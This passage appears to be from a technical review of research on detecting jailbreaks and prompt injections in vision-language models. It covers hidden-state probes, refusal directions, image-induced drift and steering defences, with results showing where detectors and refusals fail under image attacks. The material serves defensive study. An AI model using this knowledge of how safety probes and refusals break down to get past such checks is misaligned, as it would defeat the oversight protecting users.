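In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested whether a strict threshold still works on different data. Their detector targets jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to override what its operator or user wants. At a given layer, SALLIE compares the hidden state of the input's last token with those of about 65,000 labelled text and image examples and finds the nearest neighbours. The layer's score is the share of these neighbours that are malicious,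 so 4 out of 5 gives 0.8. SALLIE averages the scores over a range of layers and compares the result with a threshold.

Azov and colleagues chose the detector's settings on validation data so that at most 0.1 per cent of harmless inputs would trigger an alarm, then tested it on data from other sources. The table gives the results in per cent for three small VLMs.

| Model | Harmless text flagged | Harmless images flagged | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed |
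|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 | 0 | 24 | 32 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.5 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 59 |

The false-alarm rate reached 60 times its target on Gemma's text and 110 times on Phi's images. The team also ran the nearest-neighbour version of RCS on the same data with the same target, and the method flagged 32 per cent of harmless text on Phi and 34 per cent of harmless images on Gemma. Calibrating on validation data therefore does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate. HiddenDetect kept its false alarms low but missed every image jailbreak. These all came from FigStep, on which HiddenDetect's developers had reported an AUROC of up to 0.85.

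SALLIE's average scores also hid a complete failure on Gemma, where it caught 99 per cent of the injections in one collection but none of the 140 in another, called Astra. The team had turned the Astra injections into images using a template absent from training. On Phi, SALLIE caught all 140. When the researchers averaged Gemma's hidden states over all tokens instead of reading only the last, SALLIE caught 76 per cent of the Astra injections. Gemma's hidden states therefore contained the information needed to detect them, but SALLIE missed it when reading only the last token at the chosen threshold. Averaging over tokens does not solve the problem in general, since on text it flagged more than 80 per cent of harmless inputs.

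A further test used Gemma-4-E2B, which had not been used to choose the number of neighbours or the layers. Reusing the other models' settings gave an F1 score of 0.68 on images, where F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Resetting only the threshold raised the score to 0.98 on images and from 0.62 to 0.79 on text. The ranking of inputs had mostly carried over to the new model, but the threshold had not. Nothing worked well for SmolVLM2.

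A detector for planted instructions could learn to flag any unusual text on a screen. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer from screenshots. A probe separated screens with malicious overlays from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998, but the AUROC was only 0.537 for separating screens with harmless overlays, such as tips and marketing banners, from clean ones. The probe was therefore not reacting to overlays in general. But the harmless overlays contained a different amount of text and did not read like instructions, so the probe may respond to any instruction on the screen, malicious or not.

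### When the request asks for a box instead of an answer

A request can be just as harmful when it asks for a different form of answer. Many VLMs can point to an object or draw a box around it, and a robot or program can act on the coordinates. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair share an image and a question, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for a point or a box. For the door photograph, both might ask which part of the lock a burglar should attack.

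On average, five VLMs refused between 44 and 76 per cent of questions, depending on the type of harm, and between 13 and 19 per cent of the matching requests to locate something.

The team then examined the hidden states of two of the models. They subtracted the average hidden state of harmless Alpaca instructions from that of harmful AdvBench requests, all text only, and scaled this direction so that the harmless average sat at 0 and the harmful average at 1. At layer 20 of VisionReasoner-7B, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL, harmful requests to locate something clustered near the harmless end, while the matching questions were more scattered and reached further towards the harmful end. A threshold on this direction would therefore miss many harmful requests that differ from detectable ones only in the type of answer they ask for.

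It is less clear what the model has lost. Shayegani and colleagues call the direction a refusal direction, but models usually refuse AdvBench requests, so the direction mixes harm with refusal. When the model prepares to output coordinates, its hidden states might contain less information about harm. They might also contain the same information in another direction and lack only the signal that a refusal is coming. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests to locate things could distinguish these possibilities. If it could separate the two kinds of request, the hidden states would still contain information about harm, outside the direction found from text examples.

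Safety training showed a similar gap. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on refusals of questions, its refusal rate for locating requests dropped to between 0 and 3 per cent. Training it on refusals of locating requests improved its refusal of both questions and locating requests.

### One boundary or several

If different kinds of harmful requests shift the hidden state in different directions, a single flat boundary might not catch them all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, studied this in text-only models, using household instructions for robots. Some instructions are openly harmful, such as "ignite the curtain", while others describe a dangerous action in harmless words, such as "microwave an egg". The paper calls both kinds jailbreaks, although neither disguises a request.

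The researchers trained one probe to separate openly harmful instructions from safe ones and another to separate physically dangerous ones from safe ones, then measured the angle between the two weight vectors. The angle was between 72 and 76 degrees in four sizes of Qwen2.5. Part of it is noise, because each probe also fits chance patterns in its few hundred examples. To estimate the noise, they split the unsafe instructions at random 200 times and trained a pair of probes on each split. For Qwen2.5-3B, the only model they checked this way, the random splits gave an average angle of 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 76 degrees for the real split.

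In that model, the two kinds of harm thus differ by about 16 degrees more than chance, out of a total of 76. Part of the difference may also come from the labels. The researchers sorted the unsafe instructions with a list of 25 keywords, so one probe may have learned to detect those words.

A probe trained on openly harmful instructions caught only 20 to 33 per cent of physically dangerous ones, while a probe trained on physically dangerous instructions caught 68 to 85 per cent of openly harmful ones. Yet a single linear probe trained on both kinds was 86 to 88 per cent accurate, and it wrongly flagged 12 to 14 per cent of safe instructions.

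Both findings can be true. For example, if safe inputs lie at (0, 0), one kind of harm at (4, 0) and another at (0, 4), the line x = 2 separates only the first kind from the safe inputs, while the line x + y = 2 separates both. Different directions therefore don't rule out a single boundary, but a probe can find that boundary only if its training data include both kinds of harm.

A single flat boundary becomes less accurate as it covers more kinds of harm. Suppose the points scatter around each centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best flat boundary then classifies 97.7 per cent of points correctly with one kind of harm, and 92.1 per cent with two kinds at right angles. With 16 kinds, a boundary that treats them all alike classifies only 69.1 per cent correctly, because each kind's shift along the common direction shrinks as the number of kinds grows. Sixteen separate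 boundaries, with an alarm if an input crosses any of them, could catch about 91 per cent of harmful inputs and pass 95 per cent of harmless ones.

Real kinds of harm overlap more than this. Wang and colleagues found that the average shifts of their two groups were 49 to 68 degrees apart. If the shifts are equally long, a probe direction halfway between them captures 83 to 91 per cent of each group's distance from the safe average, which helps to explain why one probe could work for both groups.

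A word-counting classifier was almost 80 per cent accurate on the same instructions, so the team also built a test in which individual words don't show whether an instruction is dangerous. The danger depends on the combination of an object and the place where the robot puts it, and each object and place appears in both safe and dangerous instructions. On combinations absent from training, the word-counting classifier did worse than chance, the probe on Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.718, and a control probe trained on arbitrary labels scored 0.398. The hidden states carry some information about the danger itself, but a linear probe detects it much less accurately than the earlier figures suggest.

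Training can also choose the wrong boundary. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared three ways of reading safety from the hidden states of nine text-only models, using seven safety benchmarks. At each layer, it measured an input's distance to the average safe and unsafe hidden states, its distance to its nearest neighbours in each group, and its position relative to a trained linear boundary. The points equally far from the two averages form a hyperplane, which is the boundary that the difference-of-means direction gives with its threshold at the midpoint. The first and third methods therefore both draw flat boundaries, but in different places.

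On familiar data, trained boundaries combined across layers had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.911 for the difference-of-means directions. But when Sim and Park left one benchmark out of training and tested on the hardest ones, the difference-of-means directions separated the groups more reliably. This is probably because a trained boundary also fits small regularities in its training data that don't hold elsewhere, while the difference between averages follows the broadest shift.

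For VLMs, the closest evidence on this point comes from Azov and colleagues. They trained their detector, SALLIE, on a pooled set of text and image examples, but it worked best with different settings for each. On Gemma-3, it used the first 17 layers for text and the last 17 for images. Because SALLIE is a nearest-neighbour detector, this result only suggests that a linear boundary would also need separate versions for text and images.

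## What adding an image does to the boundary

Azov and colleagues' detector worked best with different settings for text and images. This may be because the model represents harm differently in the two, so that each needs its own boundary. Or an image might shift every hidden state in roughly the same direction, so that a single boundary could serve both if it were shifted the same way. Several groups have tested this by comparing the same request with and without an image, building on a finding about text-only models.

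### The refusal direction in text

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model they computed difference-of-means directions between harmful and harmless instructions and picked the one with the clearest effect on refusal. If r̂ is that direction, scaled to length 1, this operation removes it from a hidden state h:

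h′ = h − (h·r̂) r̂

Removing the direction at every layer and token stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These interventions show that the direction affects whether text models refuse, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot show.

An image could disturb such a boundary in several ways. Suppose a text boundary gives an input with hidden state h the score w·h + b, and harmful inputs score above zero. An image that shifts the hidden state by m changes the score by w·m. The invented scores below illustrate possible effects.

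| Case | Harmless request | Harmful request | What would repair the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | −3 | 3 | Nothing to repair |
| The image displaces both groups equally | −7 | −1 | A new constant b |
| The image compresses the gap | −4.3 | −3.7 | A new b helps a little |
| The image moves the difference to another direction | −4 | −4 | A new direction w |

A text-trained probe would classify every image input as safe in all three image cases, so its failure on images does not show which case applies.

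### A shift towards "safe"

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, compared requests that differ mainly in whether part of the content is a picture or text. They took harmful and harmless requests with related images and replaced each image with a VLM's description of it. For the door photograph, the text version would be the question plus a sentence about a locked door with a note on it.

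They then trained a probe at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Probes trained and tested on the text versions reached about 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers. The same probes reached only about 60 per cent on the image versions, because they classified about 95 per cent of the harmless requests and 70 per cent of the harmful ones as safe. Probes trained on the image versions did little better, at about 65 per cent.

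To measure the shift, Zou and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the text versions alone and reversed it, so that their safe direction s points from harmful to harmless requests. For each request, the image-induced shift is m = h(image version) − h(text version), and it splits into two parts:

safety-relevant part = [(m·s) / (s·s)] × s

remainder = m − safety-relevant part

For example, suppose the text version of the door request has the hidden state (1, 1), the image version has (6, 6), and s = (3, 4). The shift m is (5, 5), so m·s = 35 and s·s = 25. The safety-relevant part is 1.4 × (3, 4) = (4.2, 5.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), so most of this shift makes the request look safer.

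Zou and colleagues compared the average shift with s for different groups of harmful requests. The cosine was above 0.7 for requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. This fits the idea that the shift causes the failure, but the causation could also run the other way. A model that is about to comply for some other reason may have a hidden state that resembles the ones it computes for harmless text.

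When Zou and colleagues paired the harmful text requests with a blank image, the shift still pointed partly towards the safe side, and some of the requests succeeded. The harm was in the text, so the model had not simply failed to read it from a picture. They conclude that the presence of an image causes the shift, whatever the image shows. Even a blank image adds many image tokens to the sequence. VLMs mostly inherit their refusals from a language model trained on text, so those extra tokens may move the hidden state away from the region where that training had its effect.

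Their correction, ShiftDC, subtracts the safety-relevant part of what the image added and keeps the rest. In the door example, the corrected state is (6, 6) − (4.2, 5.6) = (1.8, 0.4). Its score along s is 1.8 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 7, the same as the text version's. The two scores match for any input because the correction removes exactly what the image added along s. So at the corrected layer, the model's position between "safe" and "harmful" comes entirely from the description of the image.

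That limits what ShiftDC's success proves. After the correction, harmful and harmless image inputs separated clearly in a plot of LLaVA-1.5's hidden states, but the separation could have come from the descriptions rather than the original states. The method also misses anything the description omits. If the VLM describes the door but leaves out the note, ShiftDC removes whatever evidence of burglary the photograph contributed along s.

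On MM-SafetyBench, ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it answered, from 69.3 to 39.7 per cent when the image contained the harmful phrase as text, and from 45.4 to 38.0 per cent when the image was a generated picture of the harmful subject. The rate without images was 49.2 per cent, so the generated pictures had not raised it. Nor did they raise it for two of the other four models, MiniGPT-4 and ShareGPT4V, which suggests that text in an image weakens safety more than a picture does.

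ShiftDC barely changed scores on general benchmarks, and it changed the share of harmless inputs misclassified as unsafe by between −0.4 and +1.6 percentage points. But it requires the model to write a description and process a second version of each request before answering.

Other corrections remove more of the hidden state than ShiftDC does. The 2024 study of safety alignment degradation, by researchers at Amazon, estimated the shift that images cause and moved hidden states back towards those of text-only requests. With images, the share of unsafe responses from LLaVA 7B fell from 61.53 per cent to as low as 3.15 per cent. *VLM-Guard*, from 2025, takes a safety direction from the language model inside the VLM and projects the VLM's hidden states onto the space perpendicular to it. This removes everything along that direction, whereas ShiftDC removes only what the image contributed.

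### Drift at right angles to refusal

ShiftDC treats the remainder of the shift as harmless visual information. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* that this remainder also weakens refusal. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, which all accept images, audio and video.

Their refusal direction comes from harmful text requests only, sorted by what the model did:

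r = mean(h, refused) − mean(h, answered)

Because every request is harmful, r cannot simply reflect whether a request is harmful, as Zou and colleagues' direction can. But the requests come from AdvBench, and aligned models refuse most of them, so the second average may be based on few examples.

For the drift direction, they took 472 harmful requests from Omni-SafetyBench, a collection that expresses each request in text, images, audio, video and combinations of these. They averaged the differences between the other versions and the text version, then removed the part along r:

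g_raw = mean[h(other version) − h(text version)]

g = g_raw − [(g_raw·r) / (r·r)] × r

If r were parallel to s in the door example, this would leave (0.8, −0.6), the part ShiftDC keeps. Each input then has two coordinates, a refusal score h·r and a drift score h·g.

**Conditional refusal separability.** The researchers wanted to know whether r still distinguishes refused from answered requests once an input has drifted. They grouped harmful inputs with similar drift scores and computed a silhouette coefficient from their refusal scores. For each input, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group (refused or answered) and b its average distance to the other group. The input's coefficient is

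(b − a) / max(a, b)

and conditional refusal separability (CRS) is the average over all inputs in the window. It ranges from −1 to 1. If two refused requests score 8 and 10 and two answered ones score 2 and 4, CRS is 0.66. If the refused requests score 5 and 7 and the answered ones 4 and 6, it is −0.25, because the two groups overlap.

In all three models, CRS fell and attack success rose as drift increased. Guo and colleagues call this *safety geometry collapse*. The effect is clearest in MiniCPM-o, where image-only inputs drifted furthest.

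That pattern alone does not show that drift causes the failures. Guo and colleagues also found that inputs of the same type have similar drift scores, whether or not the model refuses them. Comparing low and high drift therefore largely means comparing types of input, such as audio and images, which differ in many other ways. CRS compares harmful requests only with one another, so its fall does not show that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

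**Subtracting the drift.** The intervention addresses the causal question more directly. At every layer, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the drift direction from the hidden states of the input:

h′ = h − λg

Because g is perpendicular to r, the subtraction does not change the refusal score at that layer (h′·r = h·r). Attack success still generally fell as λ rose. In Qwen3-Omni, refused and answered requests also became easier to separate in later layers.

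To see how refusal recovered, they made a small correction in the earlier layers and measured how far the refusal score changed later. If h₀ is the original state and h̃ the state after the earlier correction, the change is

S = (h̃·r − h₀·r) / ||r||

S grew in the middle and late layers. It was much larger for harmful inputs than for harmless ones, and larger for harmful requests that the model had originally answered than for those it had refused. This is evidence that these models still processed some information about harm that did not affect whether they refused. The part of the shift perpendicular to refusal is therefore also relevant to safety, because later layers can turn a change in it into a refusal.

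A large λ damaged the models' general abilities, so Guo and colleagues built ReGap, which adjusts the strength of the correction to the input. It first tries a small correction with λ = 0.1, then applies a strong one if S exceeds a threshold and a weak one otherwise. The table compares ReGap with their version of ShiftDC and with plain refusal steering, which adds r to the last token's hidden state at every layer. MMMU-Pro is a set of difficult questions about images with up to ten answer options. All figures are percentages.

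| Model | Method | Attack success, Omni-SafetyBench images | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | None | 82.1 | 76.8 | 25.0 |
| | ShiftDC | 53.0 | 46.3 | 25.2 |
| | Refusal steering | 3.5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| | ReGap | 17.1 | 14.2 | 25.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | None | 86.4 | 69.8 | 43.4 |
| | ShiftDC | 70.7 | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| | Refusal steering | 6.5 | 23.6 | 16.2 |
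| | ReGap | 30.6 | 65.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | None | 83.8 | 58.1 | 50.0 |
| | ShiftDC | 54.1 | 26.9 | 40.4 |
| | Refusal steering | 49.8 | 21.0 | 25.6 |
| | ReGap | 48.5 | 36.3 | 50.6 |

Refusal steering reduced attack success the most in five of the six comparisons, but it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on MMMU-Pro to roughly chance. ReGap preserved accuracy in all three models. ShiftDC lowered accuracy on images only slightly in the two smaller models and by about ten points in the largest. On an audio benchmark, it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 66.0 to 3.2 per cent.

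ReGap's safety gains did not carry over reliably to new data. In MiniCPM-o, ReGap cut attack success by 56 points on images from Omni-SafetyBench, the collection used for calibration, but by only 4 on MM-SafetyBench. This may be because its weak correction for images in MiniCPM-o is zero, so inputs that do not pass the threshold get no correction. If most MM-SafetyBench requests fell below the threshold set on Omni-SafetyBench, ReGap would have left them unchanged. ShiftDC did better than ReGap on MM-SafetyBench in two of the three models.

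In ReGap's listed settings for audio with text in MiniCPM-o, the strong correction is zero and the weak one is negative, so the method never subtracts drift from these inputs. Attack success on them still fell from 35.2 to 16.6 per cent, so either the listed settings are wrong or something other than drift correction caused the improvement.

### Safe images that look like refusals

Zou and colleagues found that images move requests towards the safe side, which should lead to too few refusals. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found almost the opposite problem. They subtracted the average hidden state of accepted harmless text requests from that of refused harmful ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction d. They then pushed hidden states along d in proportion to how far they already pointed that way:

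h′ = h + α (h·d) d

The test used ViSU, a set of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images, and the models had to describe each image. In most layers, the push made Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, although d came from text alone. But the models also refused many safe images, and at layer 10 Gemma 3 refused 96.4 per cent of them.

This happened because the hidden states of safe and unsafe images both had a large component along d. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to a component that images share regardless of content. To estimate it, they averaged the models' hidden states for images of random plain colours to get μ, then used h − μ to decide whether to push the state and in which direction. If (h − μ)·d is negative, the method leaves the state alone. Otherwise, it limits the size of the push to the distance between the state and the nearer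 of the two text averages. They call the full method MARS.

The next table shows the percentages of safe and unsafe ViSU images refused, followed by the change in MMMU-Pro accuracy, in points, under the full method.

| Model | No steering (safe / unsafe) | Without re-centring | Full method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 | +0.1 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 | 0.0 |
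| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 | −11.1 |

Eight coloured images gave almost the same results as 128. Two side effects remain substantial. InternVL refused to describe one safe image in ten, and Qwen3.5 lost nearly a third of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, although it refused almost no safe ViSU images. For comparison, the trained classifier of Wang and colleagues refused 71.1 per cent of the safe images on Gemma 3.

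Re-centring subtracts the same vector from every state, so it lowers every score by the same amount:

(h − μ)·d = h·d − μ·d

Subtracting a shared component cannot move safe and unsafe images further apart along d. It changes the position of zero, the point at which the method starts to push. This replaces the probe's constant b and keeps its direction w. D'Incà and colleagues report that their separation score improved, but that score uses cosines, which also depend on the length of h, and subtracting a large shared component makes the states shorter. Their result is therefore good evidence that images displace the boundary in these models. It also shows that the raw states already contained whatever difference along d the method uses.

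The two studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Zou and colleagues measured how far a request moved from its text version, while D'Incà and colleagues measured where image inputs lie relative to zero. Suppose harmful text scores 10 on a refusal scale, harmless text scores 4, and all image inputs score about 7. Harmful requests then move 3 points towards the safe side, as in the first study, but every image input still scores well above zero, as in the second. The models and tasks also differ. In the ViSU test, the request is always harmless and only the image may be unsafe, whereas many of Zou and colleagues' requests are harmful.

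### Five models with random controls

Guo and colleagues compared different strengths of one drift direction, which does not rule out that any large push would disturb a jailbreak. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B at three layers each, for 15 combinations. For requests that each model refused as plain text, they recorded the hidden state with no image, with a harmless image and with a jailbreak image.

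In all 15 combinations, adding a harmless image moved every request in broadly the same direction. Jailbreak images produced nearly the same average direction as harmless ones, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99. This supports the conclusion from blank images that much of the shift comes from the presence of an image and little from what it shows.

The audit then compared the shift with a refusal direction calculated from refused and answered text requests. The cosine was positive in all 15 combinations, with a mean of 0.35 and a range from 0.17 to 0.65. Yin and colleagues do not say which way their refusal direction points. Their discussion implies that it runs from refusal to compliance, which would mean that images push hidden states towards compliance, in agreement with Zou and colleagues. If it runs the other way, images push hidden states towards refusal. The first reading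 is more likely, because subtracting the direction usually raised the refusal rate and did not lower it in any combination.

A cosine of 0.35 means that about 12 per cent of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction, and even the maximum cosine of 0.65 gives only 42 per cent. The rest of the shift is perpendicular to that direction, and Guo and colleagues' experiment shows why that part also matters.

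Yin and colleagues calculate odds of about 1 in 33,000 that all 15 cosines would be positive by chance. That calculation treats the three layers from each model as independent, which they are not. Counting each of the five models once, the odds are 1 in 32. They also compare the cosine with the value expected for random vectors, which is close to zero in thousands of dimensions. But hidden states do not vary equally in all directions, so two unrelated contrasts inside one model can also align. A better baseline would be the cosine between the image shift and some other text direction, such as the one separating questions from commands.

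In LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the average harmless-image shift at layer 16 alone, scaled to the length of each request's own shift, raised the refusal rate from 15.9 to 61.9 per cent. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left the refusal rate at 15.9 per cent. Subtracting the shift at a single layer clearly beat the random control in 13 of the 15 combinations, which is strong evidence that the direction of the shift matters and not just its size.

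The size of the benefit is much less certain. These rates come from searching for refusal phrases at the first step of the answer. That search counted 11 to 32 per cent of answers as refusals before any correction, and the average gain was 41 points. When a language model judged the answers, it counted 81 to 95 per cent as refusals before any correction, and the average gain was 8 points. In a second run of the same correction on the same layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a different mix of prompts, refusals rose only to 34.9 per cent.

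The audit also ranked several defences by refusals gained and accuracy lost on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. No defence was best for every model. Subtracting the shift was among the best choices for LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral, but an instruction to ignore the image did better on Qwen2.5-VL. The model still used the image despite that instruction, since its accuracy on the audit's Chinese-language questions stayed at 73.5 per cent, compared with 26.5 per cent when the researchers removed the image. The instruction may therefore have worked as a general warning.

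The ranking is weak evidence about the published methods. The audit's version of ShiftDC subtracts the difference between the average shifts for jailbreak and harmless images, whereas the original removes the part of each request's own shift that lies along the text-based safe direction. The audit's version of the Amazon correction uses a text-only refusal direction, but Zou and colleagues describe the original as removing the image's influence, which is closer to the audit's own image-shift method. The MMBench accuracies for that refusal direction and for the image shift are identical in all 15 combinations, on two separate question sets. Two different directions are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

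Yin and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-13B's shift direction in Pixtral-12B, and Pixtral's in LLaVA. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.04, and neither recovered any refusals in the other model. The paper takes this as evidence that the shift is specific to each architecture. But the two models were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect the 500th number in one model's hidden state to represent the same thing as the 500th in the other's. Even if images affected refusal in the same way in both models, the directions would probably not match.

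### One displaced boundary or several

The evidence favours the view that text and images share one refusal direction, but that images shift the boundary. D'Incà and colleagues used a direction from text to make five VLMs refuse more unsafe images, and adjusting the zero point removed most of the false refusals. In the audit, the image shift had a component along the text refusal direction in every model. Guo and colleagues estimated a separate refusal direction for each type of input in Omni-SafetyBench and found them highly similar, especially at the last layer.

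The agreement at the last layer is weaker support than it looks, because a refusal tends to start with the same words whether the request came as text or as a picture. Two separate ways of recognising harm could therefore lead to the same refusal direction. A model may also represent harmfulness along a different direction from refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* finds that visual safety needs many more directions than text safety, which suggests that recognition is less uniform than refusal.

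Displacement explains only part of the drop. If images had only moved the boundary, Zou and colleagues' probes would have recovered once trained on image inputs, because training can choose a new constant and even a new direction. They recovered about 5 of the 30 points they had lost. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, it seems that either images compressed the difference between harmful and harmless requests or the models never extracted the harm from the picture. But the result depends heavily on the data. Wang and colleagues' plain probe on LLaVA-1.5 did far better on MM-SafetyBench than on VLGuard.

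A simple experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would train a probe on text requests, then test it on image versions with matched harmless controls. They would first refit only the constant b on some of the image inputs, then refit both b and w. Any accuracy gained from the new constant would measure displacement, and any further gain from the new direction would measure how much images need their own boundary. If the fully refitted probe still did worse on images than the original probe did on text, the remaining gap would come from compression or from harmful content that the model had not extracted from the image.

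## Harm that exists only in the combination of image and text

In the door example, the photograph shows a note saying that someone is away, and the text asks how to open a lock without its key. Both are common and neither is harmful alone, but together they suggest a burglary. Inputs like this are the strictest test of a boundary in the fusion layers, because a probe that relies on the text or the image alone should fail on them.

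Models can fail on such inputs. *MSTS* (2025) is a test suite with 400 English prompts of this kind, including the question "Should I hang them?" paired with a picture of a person. One model answered yes to this prompt but no when the same request came entirely in text. MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.0 per cent of the prompts with images and 2.3 per cent of their text-only equivalents.

### Four versions of one request

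Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, used a design that crosses images with questions. They took 167 pairs from SIUO, a benchmark in which the image and the question are each harmless alone. In one pair, a user says that the place looks beautiful and that they want to lie down and sleep, and the photograph shows a railway track. For each pair, Lee and colleagues replaced the image with a harmless one, the question with an ordinary one, or both. The same four cells for the door, with the hidden state in each, look like this:

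| | "What colour is this door?" | "How do I open this without the key?" |
|---|---|---|
| Note: "Key snapped in lock, use side door" | h₀ | h₀ + ρ |
| Note: "Away until Sunday, parcels to no. 12" | h₀ + τ | h₀ + τ + ρ + ξ |

The image effect τ is the change that the "away" note causes when the question is ordinary. The prompt effect ρ is the change that the question about the key causes when the note is ordinary. The interaction ξ is the change that remains when both are present, after subtracting τ and ρ. Lee and colleagues introduce this split as an assumption, but for a single item it fits any four vectors, because ξ is defined as the remainder. An assumption is needed only to interpret ξ as the model's understanding of the combination.

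### Two clues that add up

A probe can isolate the harmful cell even if ξ is zero. Suppose the "away" note adds 1 to the probe's score because it mentions an absent occupant, and the question adds 1 because it asks how to get past a lock. The four cells then score 0, 1, 1 and 2, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the harmful cell from the other three, and the AUROC is 1.0. The probe would give the same scores if the model had never connected the note to the question.

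The contrast that measures the interaction subtracts both single effects:

interaction = score(both) − score(image only) − score(question only) + score(neither)

Here "image only" means the "away" note with the ordinary question, and "question only" means the question about the key with the ordinary note. For the additive probe, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the harmful cell scored 5 instead of 2, the interaction would be 3. The same subtraction on the hidden states leaves exactly ξ.

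An ordinary difference of means does not remove the single effects. Lee and colleagues used two replacement images and two replacement questions per item, so each harmful input has five harmless counterparts. In the additive example these score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.8, and the harmful input scores 1.2 above that average. In their notation, the difference between the group averages is

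mean(harmful) − mean(harmless) = ξ + ⅗ (τ + ρ)

so a direction computed this way may consist entirely of the two separate clues.

A non-zero interaction doesn't prove understanding either, because it depends on the scale of measurement. Squaring the additive scores gives 0, 1, 1 and 4, which raises the interaction to 2 without adding information. Decoder layers are non-linear, so almost any image and question will show some interaction. Researchers would need to compare ξ for harmful pairs with ξ for harmless pairs whose image and text fit together equally well.

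The same problem arises outside safety. *VLTest* (2026) is a method for finding errors that occur only when an image and its text both change slightly. In one example, a model accepted a caption of a tennis match after either the court's colouring or the caption's wording changed, but rejected it after both changed. Two small, independent drops in the model's confidence could together have lowered it below a threshold and caused this error, so the method also computes an interaction from the four combinations of original and changed image and text.

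### A control that neither input can solve

Researchers testing for joint understanding must first rule out that a probe is using only the image or only the text. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked five public benchmarks and found such a shortcut in each. MSSBench is meant to test whether a situation makes a request unsafe, but each of its 578 images appears with several requests and always has the same label. Probes on the image tokens alone, which come before the question and so cannot encode it, reached an AUROC of about 0.88 to 0.90 on unseen images. When the same photographs appeared in training and test data, image file size alone predicted the label perfectly.

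Pairing the same photograph with a harmless and a harmful request prevents a probe from separating the two cases by the image alone, but lets it separate them by the text alone. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photograph with a plain grey image in such pairs, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.939 with the photograph.

They therefore built a control with the same four cells as the door example. Each of its 600 groups crosses a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to act and a request to describe. Only the hazardous scene with the request to act is unsafe. A probe that uses only the text gives the action request the same score in both scenes, so it can rank the unsafe input first in at most half the groups. Its AUROC can still reach 0.83, which would look respectable if reported alone. The probe reaches that score by ranking the unsafe input above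 both descriptions and tying it with the other action request, which gives (1 + 1 + ½) / 3.

The table shows the percentage of groups in which a linear probe ranked the unsafe input first. The probes in the first three rows read layer 11 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 7 of SmolVLM2-2.2B.

| Input to the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone or request alone | At most 50.0 | At most 50.0 |
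| Image and request, processed separately | 93.0 | 85.9 |
| Image and request, processed together | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Processed together, last layer tested | 83.1 | 55.6 |

The second row is the additive example with real data. Zhang and colleagues ran the image and the request through the model separately and concatenated the two hidden states. A linear probe on the concatenated vector adds a score for the image to a score for the request, so it can't represent any interaction between them. The probe still found the unsafe input in most groups.

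Processing the image and text together added 2.8 points in Qwen3-VL. If about a fifth of the groups were in the test set, as in the study's other splits, that is a gain of three or four groups. The 7.1-point gain in SmolVLM2 is larger, but the joint hidden state may contain a clearer copy of each clue and no new judgement about the pair. In the last layer tested, the joint probes did worse than probes on separately processed inputs, which scored 85.9 and 80.3 per cent.

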